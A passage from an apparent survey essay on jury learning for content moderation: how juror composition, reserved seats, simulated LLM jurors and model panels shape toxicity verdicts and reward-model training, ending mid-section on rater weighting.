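The verdict depends on who votes as well as on the voting rule. The simplest method is to draw jurors at random from everyone, but a small random jury often has no members from a small group. If a group makes up 5% of the population, the chance that a jury of n people includes none of its members is 0.95ⁿ. That is 54% for a jury of 12 and 21% for a jury of 30. A jury would need 59 members to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

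Jury learning can reserve seats instead, but then someone has to decide how many. Suppose a comment insults this 5% group. Its members would rate the comment 2.6 on average, everyone else would rate it 0.7, and the platform removes comments that average 1 or more. Three common principles lead to two different verdicts:

| Principle | Seats for the group (of 12) | Jury's average | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
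| Match the population | 1 (0.6, rounded up) | 0.86 | Stays |
| Give extra seats to people the comment attacks | 4 | 1.33 | Removed |
| Give every group equal seats | 6 | 1.65 | Removed |

Proportional seats are easy to defend because the jury mirrors the public, but a group with one seat in twelve will rarely change a verdict. In this example, a second seat would be enough to change it.

If every group gets the same number of seats, the jury's makeup depends on how the designer defines the groups. If White, Black, Hispanic and Asian jurors share twelve seats equally, each group gets three. If the designer counts East Asian and South Asian jurors as separate groups, Asian jurors together get about five seats, although the population hasn't changed.

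People usually justify extra seats by arguing that some jurors understand a comment better than others do. Gordon and colleagues suggest that LGBTQ+ people may be better informed than the general public about transphobic comments, and that in medicine a developer may want to give more weight to doctors with particular training. Jurors can also be chosen because they have a stake in the subject. *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of YouTube comments about celebrity controversies, recruited 30 students, 17 activists and 10 researchers who were interested in "cancelling", instead of crowd workers. Such people may read the comments more carefully, but they aren't typical users either.

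Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, traces these disagreements to three different reasons for following an annotator's judgement:

- **Extension.** Annotators stand in for the developer, who should pick people likely to agree with the developer's own views. OpenAI's InstructGPT project in 2022 tended to turn down annotators who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time.
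- **Evidence.** Annotators know something the developer doesn't. To find out what the community thinks, the developer needs a representative sample. To find out what harms people, the developer needs a wide range of people who might be harmed, and their exact proportions matter less.
- **Authority.** Annotators have a right to decide, like a small legislature. Nobody elected them, so their claim to this right depends on random or representative selection.

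Coyne classifies jury learning under authority because it is about who decides. That classification fits a proportional jury well, but it fits less well when the developer has given half the seats to one small group, even though Coyne allows that minorities may deserve more influence than their numbers give them. The better defence of such a jury is that its members know more about the harm. That defence rests on evidence rather than authority, so a platform that uses it should be able to show that these jurors judge the harm better.

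### Conditional juries

A platform can use different juries for different comments. Gordon and colleagues call a jury conditional if its composition depends on the case. In their sample code, six of the twelve seats never change. Six women fill the others if a tweet contains "#metoo", and six Black jurors fill them if it contains "#blm". In another example, a news-sharing site gives four seats to women for articles about women's rights and four to LGBTQ+ jurors for articles about LGBTQ+ rights.

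Jury learning makes it easy to change the jury by topic because the model can predict any annotator's vote on any comment. A platform with live jurors would have to find different people for each topic. These conditional juries also avoid a drawback of permanent extra seats, which give a group more say even over comments that have nothing to do with it.

However, the program that picks the jury can make mistakes. If it relied on hashtags, it would send an insult to women that lacked "#metoo" to the default jury, and a commenter who knew the rule could change the jury by adding or deleting a tag. Gordon and colleagues mention an alternative, topic modelling, which automatically sorts texts by subject. It would be harder to fool but could still misclassify a comment. Some comments also attack one group while defending another, so the rule has to specify which group gets the seats.

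### Juries designed by moderators

To see what juries people would choose, Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators of online communities, mostly on Discord, and paid them $40 each. The moderators looked at sample comments from a fictional platform, and each filled the twelve seats on a jury by gender, race and political affiliation. Two of them used "Other" to mean "anyone", so the analysis covers 16 juries.

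These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the dataset's implicit jury. Since the implicit jury was 74% White, the non-White share rose from about a quarter to about three quarters, or nine of twelve seats. The share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times as large as before, partly because only about 1% of the dataset's raters are non-binary. The shares of liberals and conservatives hardly changed.

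Thirteen of the 16 moderators said they wanted diversity, equal representation or fairness, and ten prioritized groups that the sample comments targeted. Three considered how they expected a group to vote. The moderators weren't representative themselves, since none was over 34 and 12 of the 18 were White.

Gordon and colleagues then ran the juries on the test comments. On average, 13.6% of the juries' decisions differed from those of a standard classifier. Two random raters disagreed 46.4% of the time on the comments where the decision changed, compared with 37.2% on the others. If every comment in a set split people in the same proportion, those rates would correspond to splits of about 63 to 37 and 75 to 25.

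A flipped decision isn't necessarily a better one, because there is no correct verdict to check it against. On a comment that splits people 63 to 37, either decision will leave many of them unhappy. The 13.6% figure also combines comments that the juries removed with comments that they restored.

Some of the flips may come from differences in model design rather than the choice of jurors. The standard classifier and jury learning work differently, so they could disagree about a borderline comment even if they represented the same people. A cleaner test would run jury learning twice, once with the moderators' juries and once with a jury that matches the dataset, and count how many decisions change.

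### How the mix of moderators affects each group

*Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) measures how much toxicity each group still sees after moderation, which is closer to measuring an improvement. Chen and Lee use the part of Kumar and colleagues' dataset with complete information, which covers 16,221 respondents and 102,463 comments. Respondents had rated each comment's toxicity and said whether it should be allowed or removed, or whether that "depends on the context". Chen and Lee count only "should be removed" as a vote for removal.

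Groups differ in how readily they vote to remove the same comments. After adjusting for other traits, Chen and Lee put the probability of a removal vote at 0.33 for women and 0.30 for men. Asian respondents had the highest probability of any racial group, 0.39. Yet women don't rate comments as more toxic than men do, and Asian respondents don't rate them as more toxic than White respondents do. Gordon and colleagues' jury predicts toxicity ratings, so it would miss part of what these groups want.

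The simulation works like this:

1. A program draws a team of 20 moderators from the respondents with a chosen mix, such as 90% men. Weights keep the team's other traits close to those of a reference population.
2. It takes all the comments that anyone on the team rated and assigns each one to a random team member who rated it. That person's recorded answer decides whether the comment stays.
3. It calculates how toxic each group found the comments before and after moderation.
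4. It repeats this with 2,000 different teams and averages the results.

The main outcome is

toxicity reduction = (average rating before − average rating after) / average rating before.

If women's average rating was 1.0 for the original comments and 0.8 for the remaining ones, the reduction for women would be 20%.

Chen and Lee find that a group benefits most when its own members moderate, which they call in-group protection. As the share of men on the team rises from 10% to 90%, the toxicity reduction for women falls from 22.5% to 12%. A more balanced team can help women with little loss for men. A team that resembles Reddit's moderators, about three quarters of whom are men, reduces toxicity by 15.0% for men and 12.1% for women. With a team that resembles the US population, the reductions are 14.9% for men and 17.5% for women.

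Proportional representation helps Black and LGB (lesbian, gay and bisexual) users less, and they remain the least protected even when the moderation team mirrors the US population. LGB users are as well protected as other users only when LGB people make up about 40% of the moderators, compared with about 6% of the population.

Chen and Lee also tried having five moderators vote on each comment. Under majority rule, the threshold for LGB users rises to about 70%, and Black users catch up with White users at about 60%. Chen and Lee don't state a threshold for Black users with a single moderator, but the toxicity reduction for Black users is then 5.4 points lower than for White users when 10% of moderators are Black, and 6.0 points higher when 90% are.

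Majority voting reduces a minority's influence. If 40% of moderators are LGB and each comment goes to one person, LGB moderators decide 40% of the comments. With panels of five, they have a majority on only 32% of panels. On a twelve-person jury, a 70% share would mean eight or nine seats, far more than most platforms would consider.

These thresholds aren't precise enough to use as quotas, partly because the single-moderator simulation can count the same person's opinion twice. The moderator's answer decides whether a comment stays, and their toxicity rating also goes into their group's average for that comment. If nobody else from the group rated the comment, the average is the moderator's own rating. Chen and Lee's figures imply that this applies to about 59% of Black respondents' ratings and half of LGB respondents' ratings, but only 6% of women's. Some of the in-group protection for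 small groups may therefore come from comparing moderators' decisions with their own ratings, while the result for men and women is more reliable.

The five-person votes depend less on this because most of them are predictions. Chen and Lee made these predictions with a model similar to jury learning. It predicts individual removal votes with a ROC AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.74 for a model that uses only the text. But on the most toxic comments, the differences it predicted between groups were initially about half their real size. Chen and Lee then adjusted the model to fit each group's observed votes, which restored 69% to 81% of the differences.

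Reserving seats on a predicted jury may give a group less influence than it appears to, because a Black juror's predicted vote may differ less from a White juror's than their real votes would. Lowmanstone and colleagues found that models do worse on people who disagree with others, which supports the same concern.

The outcome measure also counts the benefit of removing a comment that someone finds toxic, but not the loss to people who wanted to write or read it. A team that removed almost every comment with a trace of toxicity would score very well. Someone who cares more about free expression could accept all of Chen and Lee's numbers and still prefer a team that removes less.

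Chen and Lee also acknowledge that their respondents are American and aren't professional moderators, that the comments may not cover the full range of toxic speech, and that real platforms have appeals and several stages of review. They don't present the results as estimates for any actual platform.

### When the targeted group sees less harm

Six of the 16 moderators in Gordon and colleagues' study expected their juries to rate more comments as toxic. Giving seats to the targeted group can also lead a jury to rate fewer comments as toxic. For *ModelCitizens* (2025), Suvarna, Chance and colleagues collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. An earlier project had generated the posts with a language model. Each post got six ratings, three from members of the group it was about (the in-group) and three from other people (the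 out-group).

The in-group and out-group reached different verdicts on 27.5% of posts. In most of these cases, the out-group saw harm where the in-group didn't, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jews. For posts about Asians, the in-group more often saw harm that the out-group didn't. The two kinds of disagreement were more balanced for posts about Latinos, Mexicans and Muslims. A platform therefore can't assume that giving the targeted group more seats will make its moderation stricter.

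Suvarna and colleagues asked everyone whether a post would be toxic to the group it was about. Out-group members were guessing how other people would react, so the in-group is a natural choice of judge. The case for choosing the in-group is weaker if the question is whether a platform should delete the post, because that decision affects everyone who uses the platform.

Suvarna and colleagues also trained the same language model, Llama-3.1-8B, on different sets of labels and tested how often it matched in-group verdicts on 669 other posts:

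| Labels used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Out-group | 72.3% |
| Majority of both groups | 74.9% |
| In-group | 75.2% |

Training on any of the labels helped much more than choosing one set over another. The models trained on in-group and majority labels differ by 0.3 points, or about two posts. The test also favours the in-group model, because the test answers come from the same kind of people as its training labels. The ranking might change if out-group labels were the standard. These results support asking members of the group, but they don't show that a platform must exclude everyone else.

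The in-group doesn't have one opinion either. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on reclaimed slurs, criticises comparisons between in-groups and out-groups for treating all people of colour as though they experienced hate in the same way. If LGBTQ+ people disagree about a reclaimed slur, the verdict of a jury with four LGBTQ+ seats depends on which four people fill them. This is one reason why jury learning draws many juries instead of one.

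### Choosing seats to get a result

If a jury's composition affects its verdict, someone can choose the jurors to get the verdict they want. A company could try different compositions until the jury approves of its existing policy. The tool for finding counterfactual juries would make this easier, since it shows which seats to change. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could deliberately leave out a relevant group, or seat racist jurors and get a racist classifier.

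In Coyne's terms, a developer who keeps adjusting the jury until its verdicts look right is extending their own views. Calling the result the jury's decision would then shift the blame onto people who never really had control. Gordon and colleagues raise a similar worry and insist that the organisation remains responsible for what its classifier does.

"Jury Learning" also proposes some safeguards. An organisation should publish the composition of its jury and put the jury-building tool online, so that anyone can see how a different jury would have decided. People affected by the decisions could object when the organisation leaves out certain jurors, much as lawyers in US courts can make a Batson challenge if the other side appears to be removing potential jurors because of their race. The people with a stake in the decisions could also choose the composition together, instead of leaving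 it to one developer.

These measures would expose the crudest manipulation, such as a jury with no women on it. They work best if the platform commits to a composition before it sees the verdicts, because a published composition can look fair even if the platform tried fifty others first. Someone independent also has to rule on any challenge, and a challenge can't add jurors who aren't in the data. In the moderator study, Gordon and colleagues had to drop about 4% of the requested juror descriptions because too few people in the dataset fit them. If stakeholders choose the composition together, someone still has to decide first who counts as a stakeholder.

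Even when a jury's composition is honest, manipulation is possible earlier in the process. In simulations with real ratings of chatbot safety and road hazards, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (*Feedback Gerrymandering*, 2026) found that a person who controlled which annotators judged which items could shift the trained model's scores, even though every annotator answered honestly. The number of ratings per person and per item stayed fixed, as did the group quotas in the chatbot data, so an outsider who checked only those totals would have found nothing wrong.

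One safeguard was to make half of the assignments by a public rule that ignores people's past ratings. In the road hazard data, this cut the gap between models steered towards high and low scores by about 60%. Setting quotas for the kinds of items each person judged helped with the road hazard data but not reliably with the chatbot data. Liu and colleagues conclude that an audit should cover the assignment rules and what the person making the assignments knew.

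Jury learning may be less exposed to this because it records who gave each rating, while Liu and colleagues trained their models only on each item's average rating. They didn't test jury learning, though. Recording who rates which items takes little effort in any case, and *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) had already urged developers to document how they recruit annotators and decide who labels what.

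### Traits and values

Another objection is that gender, race and age are poor stand-ins for what people think. Orlikowski and colleagues' experiment, in which random groups worked as well as real ones, supports this. So does *PluriHarms* (2026), which tested 13 demographic and psychological features as predictors of how harmful people found various prompts. Ten were statistically significant, but the features explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings. That figure understates the features' importance for choosing a jury, because most of the variation was between prompts, and people can agree that one prompt is worse than another and still disagree about where to set the cutoff.

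*P1SCO* (2026), by contrast, found that gender, age, politics, nationality and personality all helped predict people's labels in more than 28,000 annotations of social media interactions. People from the same demographic group also agreed with each other more than the whole pool did. The influence of demographics probably depends heavily on the task. According to *Beyond Consensus*, demographic traits don't consistently explain differences on less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words have similar meanings. For judgements of offensiveness, moral values have more influence than region or culture.

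Research on citizens' assemblies, panels of ordinary people who debate public policy, gives a clearer test of whether traits can stand in for views. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, drew panels of 40 from 1,151 people in the UK. They checked how well each panel matched the whole pool's level of concern about climate change. The table converts their average error into the number of seats that would have to go to someone with a different level of concern:

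| Quotas used to select the panel | Seats to change (of 40) |
|---|---|
| None (random draw) | 3.8 |
| Seven demographic traits | 3.8 |
| Demographic traits and political party | 3.6 |
| Demographic traits, party and climate concern | 1.4 |

Demographic quotas did no better than a random draw, and adding political party to them made little difference, although party and climate concern were moderately related. The only clear improvement came from asking people directly about their climate concern. Views about online comments may correlate more strongly with demographics than views about the climate do, but a platform that wants a jury with a range of views on swearing, for example, should probably ask potential jurors about it directly.

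Kalayci and colleagues also showed people pairs of imaginary assembly members and asked which one would represent them better. Shared politics and shared views on climate change mattered more than any demographic trait. One respondent wrote, "I couldn't care less about my representative's background". Another thought ethnicity, gender and disability didn't matter for who represented them personally, but still wanted the assembly to include people from those groups.

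The second answer is a good reply to the whole objection. A platform may reserve seats for Black women because they have to live with the decisions, even if race and gender are poor predictors of their votes. Poor prediction is a serious problem only if the platform uses the seats to represent a particular opinion.

Choosing jurors by their opinions makes a jury easier to rig. The best predictor of how someone will vote on toxic comments is how they voted on similar ones, so a developer who fills seats on that basis comes very close to choosing the verdict. Demographic seats are harder to rig because they track opinions less precisely. A reasonable compromise would be to ask potential jurors about their general values, then draw jurors at random in proportions that match the spread of those values in the user base.

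### Jurors' privacy

To fill a seat for a gay conservative, a platform has to know who is gay and who is conservative. It also needs each person's ratings, which can reveal a lot about their views. Gordon and colleagues warn that an attacker could recover this information from the model or link it to other records. The risk grows as seats become more specific, because another trait or two might single out one of the few dozen Hispanic conservative men in the test data.

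Privacy also conflicts with some of the safeguards against rigged juries. In Gordon and colleagues' interface, a developer can open a juror's profile to see their background and every rating they gave. If a platform put this interface online, the public could check the jury thoroughly, but the profiles would also help anyone who wanted to identify or harass a juror. It would be safer to publish only the composition, the totals and the error rates for each group, and let an independent auditor see the individual records.

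A platform can also collect less data about people. Orlikowski and colleagues argue that asking for traits that add little to the predictions may needlessly invade people's privacy. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) finds that questions about people's online preferences are very useful for predicting their ratings. These questions are less intrusive than questions about sexual orientation, for example, and the method doesn't need to link each rating to an identifiable annotator. The answers could help predict a juror's vote, but they can't show whether a jury includes any LGBTQ+ people, so a platform that promises seats to a group still has to ask who belongs to it.

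When a platform does need data about annotators' traits, Gordon and colleagues recommend telling the annotators that others might be able to recover it. They also suggest research into differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that the model depends very little on any one person. The noise would probably harm predictions for small groups the most, because it takes less noise to obscure the pattern in a few dozen people's labels than in several thousand people's.

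## Language models used as simulated jurors

Jury learning can only predict the votes of people who have already rated some comments, or at least told the platform about themselves. A platform that has no such data, or doesn't want to store it, can have a language model play the jurors instead. Developers do this in three main ways, which use very different amounts of information about real people:

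| Method | What the model gets about real people | Whom the vote stands for |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt listing demographic traits | A profile such as "a woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree", but nobody's answers | Anyone who fits the profile |
| A prompt or fine-tuning with past answers | One person's own ratings or written opinions, sometimes with traits | That person |
| A panel of different models | Nothing beyond what the models learned in training | Nobody in particular |

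### Prompts with demographic traits

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a model can predict people's ratings from their age, gender, race and education. It combined five American datasets, in which 2,614 people gave 147,297 ratings of 21,632 texts. Depending on the dataset, people judged how intimate or how positive a tweet was, how offensive a Reddit comment was, how polite an email was, or whether a chatbot conversation was safe.

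In the first experiments, which used prompts alone, describing the annotator to Llama 3, an open model from Meta, had no consistent effect. With the 8-billion-parameter version, the description mostly made no difference or slightly hurt performance, although the score for politeness rose by about 3 points out of 100. With the 70-billion-parameter version, it helped slightly on three datasets and hurt on two.

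Next, they fine-tuned the smaller version on people's real ratings. Some versions saw only the text, while others also saw the annotator's traits, an ID number for the annotator, or both:

| Added to the text | New texts, familiar annotators | New annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Traits | Small improvement | Almost none |
| ID number | Much larger improvement | Almost none |
| Traits and ID number | About the same as the ID alone | Almost none |

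A new annotator's ID number gives the model no information. The annotator's traits should have helped if the model had learned how people with those traits tend to rate texts, but apparently it hadn't.

Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that traits helped with familiar annotators because some profiles identified a single person, as an ID number would. In the sentiment data, 86 annotators were white women in their fifties with some college education, but only one was a Black woman in her eighties who hadn't finished high school. A model can learn that one woman's habits from her profile without learning anything about the groups she belongs to. When they analyzed annotators with unique and common profiles separately, the gains were largest for those with unique profiles, while those with common profiles showed no consistent gain.

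The same thing may have happened when group traits improved jury learning's predictions. Gordon and colleagues used more traits, so more of their annotators probably had a unique combination of traits.

Traits may still be useful. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that people with rare profiles may have had unusual experiences that affect their ratings. They also didn't test political views, and they mainly used one fairly small model, although a smaller check with Mistral 7B gave the same pattern. Xu and colleagues got good results from traits on toxicity data with many new annotators. But a juror made from a profile is always a new annotator, and that is the case in which traits added almost nothing.

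### Digital representatives

A model can do better with something the person actually wrote. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, trained models to stand in for particular people in a group that was trying to agree on a statement. The original groups, without any stand-ins, worked like this:

1. Three to five people in the UK each wrote an opinion on a political question, without seeing what the others wrote.
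2. An AI mediator read the opinions and drafted a consensus statement.
3. Each person wrote a critique of the draft.
4. The mediator used the critiques to revise the statement.

The "digital representative" took over only the third step. It received the question, the person's opinion, the draft and sometimes more information about the person, then wrote a critique on their behalf. Jarrett and colleagues fine-tuned two models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, on critiques by 1,828 people and tested them on 462 others.

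They didn't require the model to reproduce a person's words. What mattered was whether the group ended up with an equally acceptable statement:

gap = agreement with the statement based on real critiques − agreement with the statement based on simulated critiques.

Another model estimated how much each person would agree. Estimated agreement fell significantly when representatives without fine-tuning replaced one participant or the whole group, but fell little or not at all when the representatives were fine-tuned.

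This test can miss the loss of dissent. Jarrett and colleagues noticed that the mediator tends to disregard outlying critiques, so a representative can omit a lone objection without changing the statement much. In one example, a participant feared that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people out of the country. The larger fine-tuned model produced a critique with the same worry, while the smaller one produced a compliment about how well the draft captured the nuances of the issue.

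Similarly, if a jury usually votes eleven to one, a program could get the dissenter's vote wrong every time and still predict every verdict correctly.

The models in this experiment are old, and current ones would probably write more convincing critiques. That makes it more important to ask the people concerned whether the critiques are right, which Jarrett and colleagues leave to future work. They say that they built the representatives to simulate decisions, for example to try out a new voting procedure, and that they don't advocate using them in place of accountable humans.

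### A simulated citizens' assembly

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, went a step further and used simulated people's votes to train another model. They had found that language models make fairly consistent choices between states of the world, and that these choices show political bias. To change them, they simulated a citizens' assembly:

1. For each question, a program draws six profiles from the US Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey. A profile gives a person's age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state. The program adds a political party, choosing Democrat or Republican with equal probability.
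2. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, takes on each profile in turn and chooses between two outcomes. The outcomes range from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property.
3. The share of votes for the first outcome becomes the training target, p.
4. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, learns to choose each outcome about as often as the assembly did.

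If q₁ and q₂ are the smaller model's probabilities of choosing each outcome, training minimises

loss = −p log q₁ − (1 − p) log q₂.

When four of the six simulated citizens choose the first outcome, p is 0.67, and the loss is lowest if the model chooses that outcome two thirds of the time. The target therefore keeps some of the disagreement that a majority label would discard. A second term in the loss keeps the model's internal activity on ordinary text close to what it was before training.

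Mazeika and colleagues trained the model on about 10,000 questions and tested it on 2,550 others. Its agreement with the assembly's majority vote rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias visibly decreased.

The 90.6% result shows that a small Llama model learned to imitate a large Llama model playing the role of Americans. No real person voted on any of the questions, so the experiment can't show that the trained model moved closer to what Americans think.

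The profiles come from the census, but Llama 3.3 generates the opinions behind the simulated votes, drawing on whatever it learned about such people in training. The researchers also influenced the politics by telling the model not to assume "far left ideologies" for Democrats or "moderate ideologies" for Republicans. This pushes simulated Democrats towards the centre and simulated Republicans away from it. The assembly has no independents, and the program assigns parties at random, so a rancher in Wyoming is as likely to be a Democrat as a social worker in Massachusetts.

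Six votes also give a noisy estimate. If a large simulated population would split evenly on a question, the share on each side in a sample of six will typically be off by about 20 percentage points. Training on thousands of questions can average out much of this noise, but it can't correct consistent errors in how the model simulates Republicans or Democrats.

The simulated members also vote without hearing from each other, so the simulation lacks the deliberation that distinguishes a citizens' assembly from a poll. Mazeika and colleagues call their method preliminary and hope others will build better simulations. Comparing the simulated votes with those of a few hundred real people would be a good start. A developer could also use the same loss with real votes as the targets.

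### Panels of different models

Another approach asks several different models for their own verdicts instead of having them imitate particular people. Its usual starting point is *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga and colleagues, 2024), which proposed evaluating chatbot answers with a panel of diverse models instead of a single judge. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) cites that paper for the claim that such panels can agree better with humans and cost less.

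Language models learn from much of the same text, so they often make the same mistakes. As with a human jury, correlated errors reduce the number of independent judges that a panel is equivalent to. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, that number is n / (1 + (n − 1)r). If r is 0.3, chosen here for illustration, 32 models are equivalent to about three independent judges, and adding more models could never raise the number above 1 / r, or about 3.3.

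To measure real panels, Li and colleagues gave 32 models from ten companies 1,000 questions from each of three language tasks, with every question already labelled by 100 people. They also gave a different set of 32 models 1,000 online comments, each rated for toxicity by at least 50 people.

The formula above treats the most common human label as correct and counts the effective number of independent votes. Li and colleagues also asked how many randomly chosen people it would take to estimate the whole human vote split as accurately as the panel does. Suppose 60% of people call a comment toxic, but 90% of the models do. The panel is off by 0.3 on each of the two labels, so its squared error is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. A sample of m random people would have an average squared error of 0.48/m, which makes the panel worth 0.48 / 0.18, or about 2.7 people. Li and colleagues average both kinds of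 error over all the items before dividing:

| Task | Effective independent votes | People with an equally accurate vote split |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| The same task with image captions (SNLI) | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Which explanation fits two events better | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Whether a comment is toxic | 1.7 | 1.5 |

For toxicity, then, asking two random people would give a better estimate of how the public splits than asking all 32 models. The correlations implied by the first column are 0.43 to 0.49 on the language tasks and 0.58 on toxicity, all well above 0.3. Li and colleagues caution that the toxicity panel had different members, so the tasks aren't strictly comparable, and that these numbers aren't general rates for replacing people with models.

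Adding models would hardly help, because on the language tasks the 32 judges had already reached 94% to 96% of the limit that Li and colleagues projected for an infinitely large panel of similar models. Choosing the members more carefully helped more. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two of them with models ranked 15th or lower. This made the panel's errors 25% to 56% more diverse by their measure and the majority vote slightly more accurate, because the top models had made the same mistakes as each other. However, the researchers chose and tested these panels on the same items, so the gains could be smaller on new ones.

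These results also show the limits of giving one model many juror profiles. A hundred jurors simulated by Llama 3.3 all share its mistakes, even if their assigned ages and occupations vary widely.

### Which people the models resemble

A model without a profile still has to choose a label for each comment, and its labels may match some groups' opinions better than others'. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*. They had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash label texts from four datasets on toxicity, offensiveness and politeness, using three prompts for each dataset. They checked how often the 75,223 labels matched those of individual annotators.

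Gender, race and education made little difference to whether a model agreed with an annotator. The estimated probabilities of agreeing with one group over another were all between 0.46 and 0.55, and the favoured group changed with the dataset. For example, the models agreed more with white annotators about offensiveness, but more with non-white annotators in one of the toxicity datasets. How much people disagreed about the text was by far the best predictor of whether a model agreed with someone.

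Brown and colleagues conclude that researchers who label data with language models needn't worry much about under-representing particular groups. This conclusion doesn't address disagreement within groups. If 60% of men and 60% of women call a comment toxic, a model that labels it toxic agrees equally often with both groups and so has no gender bias, but it still disagrees with 40% of each. Brown and colleagues also combined all non-white annotators into one category, which could hide differences between, say, Black and Asian annotators.

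Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, found clearer differences. They studied "ghost predictions", labels that a model gives but no human annotator gave. Human annotators gave the "little lunatic" tweet every rating from 0 to 3, so only a 4 would be a ghost prediction. The study tested four small models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on four datasets of harmful or unacceptable posts.

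The models became less certain as people disagreed more, so a platform could use their uncertainty to decide which comments to send to human jurors. Ghost predictions are a problem for this plan. The larger models were more confident in them than the smaller ones were, so a confident vote from a simulated juror might be one that no real juror would cast.

To see whom the models resembled, Lai and colleagues scored how unexpected each annotator's labels were under a model. They then compared the quartiles of each annotator's scores with the quartiles for the model's ghost predictions. All four models consistently diverged from some groups, including annotators from sub-Saharan Africa. The measure is rough, because two people with similar quartiles can still disagree about many posts. The finding doesn't contradict Brown and colleagues' results, which didn't compare regions of the world.

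Telling a model which culture to represent helps only to a limited extent. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had five American and five mainland Chinese annotators rate 626 AI-generated images of food, clothing and buildings. As an example of a cultural difference, they write that Americans associate convenience-store food with low quality, while Chinese people associate it with fresh, reliable meals. Annotators agreed well within each group, but the two groups' average ratings had a correlation of −0.12.

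Six models rated the same images on a scale from 1 to 5, and they rarely gave a 1 or a 2. On the 213 items that American annotators had rated 2 or lower on average, only 10% to 24% of the models' ratings were that low. The most effective American profile raised this to between 22% and 27%. Showing the models five example ratings didn't help. On Chinese images, it produced more 5s and moved the models further from the American annotators, even when the examples came from Americans.

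All six models, including the three from US companies, were closer to the Chinese annotators on Chinese images. This lean may be particular to this dataset, because the Chinese annotators often gave higher ratings, so a model that avoids low ratings will be closer to them. Lee and colleagues found that some of the lean remained even when profiles restored some of the low ratings. The exact numbers deserve little weight because there were only ten annotators. But if a model avoids one end of the scale whatever its profile, a jury built from it will lack the votes of everyone who would have used that end.

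### Replacing one juror with a model

*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for a platform to check whether a model is good enough before giving it a seat on the jury. The test draws several human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how much the panel's agreement changes, repeating this over many random samples. The model passes if the results support the conclusion that disagreement grows by less than a chosen margin, which is 10% by default. For example, if the human panel's agreement is 0.60, its disagreement is 0.40, which must stay below 0.44 with the model included.

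Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations, or 95 when each model used its best prompt. Results depended heavily on the task, so a pass on one dataset is weak evidence that a model would pass on another.

For a jury on contested questions, passing can be a bad sign. A model that always gives the majority's answer increases the panel's agreement and passes easily, but each seat it takes could have gone to a dissenter. Omar and colleagues designed the main test for tasks where annotators share an underlying answer. They note that a model can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group, and suggest running the test separately within each group whose views matter.

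### Cost and consent

The case for simulated jurors is mostly practical. Even at a few cents each, human ratings become expensive on a platform with millions of comments, and a model can label a comment as soon as someone posts it. Simulated jurors also spare people from reading abuse all day, which Brown and colleagues stress. A platform that uses census profiles also doesn't have to store anyone's sexual orientation or voting record.

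Simulating more jurors does not make up for a lack of data on small groups. A dataset may include only a few dozen Hispanic conservative men, and a model can simulate a thousand, but the simulated votes contain no new information about such men. They only reflect what the model already associates with the description, and they probably vary less than real men's votes would.

Consent is harder to replace. Someone who agreed to rate 20 comments for a dollar probably didn't expect a program to be used to cast votes in their name for years. Jury learning raises this problem too, but a platform can address it when a juror is modeled on a real person. It can ask that person's permission, show them the votes it predicts for them, and let them correct a vote or withdraw. A juror made from a census profile has no such person to ask. If a simulated Black woman votes to keep a comment that most Black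 women would find degrading, there is no real juror who can object to the vote made in her name.

The method that best protects privacy also gives real people the least control. It makes sense for testing a voting rule or finding unclear guidelines before a jury of real people meets, because a bad simulated vote does little harm at that stage. For actual verdicts, it is safest on comments that nearly everyone judges the same way, because models match individual annotators least well on the comments that divide people, and those are the comments that need a jury.

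## How panel judgements train language models

A platform can put each disputed comment to a jury, real or predicted, because a comment needs only one decision. A chatbot writes a new answer to every question, and no panel can vote on all of them. Developers therefore feed the panel's judgements into training, so that the model's everyday answers reflect them. There are four main ways to do it:

| Route | What the developer does | What happens to a 60-to-40 split |
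|---|---|---|
| Choose or reweight raters | Decides whose preference labels count, and how much | The model favours the side with more weight |
| Keep separate reward models | Trains one per group and combines their scores for each decision | Both views survive until a rule picks an answer |
| Match the spread | Trains the model to give each answer as often as people do | The model answers one way about 60% of the time |
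| Write principles | Turns people's reasons into rules and trains the model to follow them | The rule survives if enough people share it |

### Reweighting the raters

In the usual kind of reward model, the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores:

P(A over B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A gap of 0 means a coin flip, and a gap of 1 means that 73% of raters should pick A. To give some raters more influence, the developer attaches a weight wᵢ to each rater's choice:

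loss = −Σ wᵢ log σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer) / Σ wᵢ.

For a single pair of answers, the loss is lowest when σ(gap) equals the weighted share of raters who chose A. If that share is s, then

gap = ln(s / (1 − s)).

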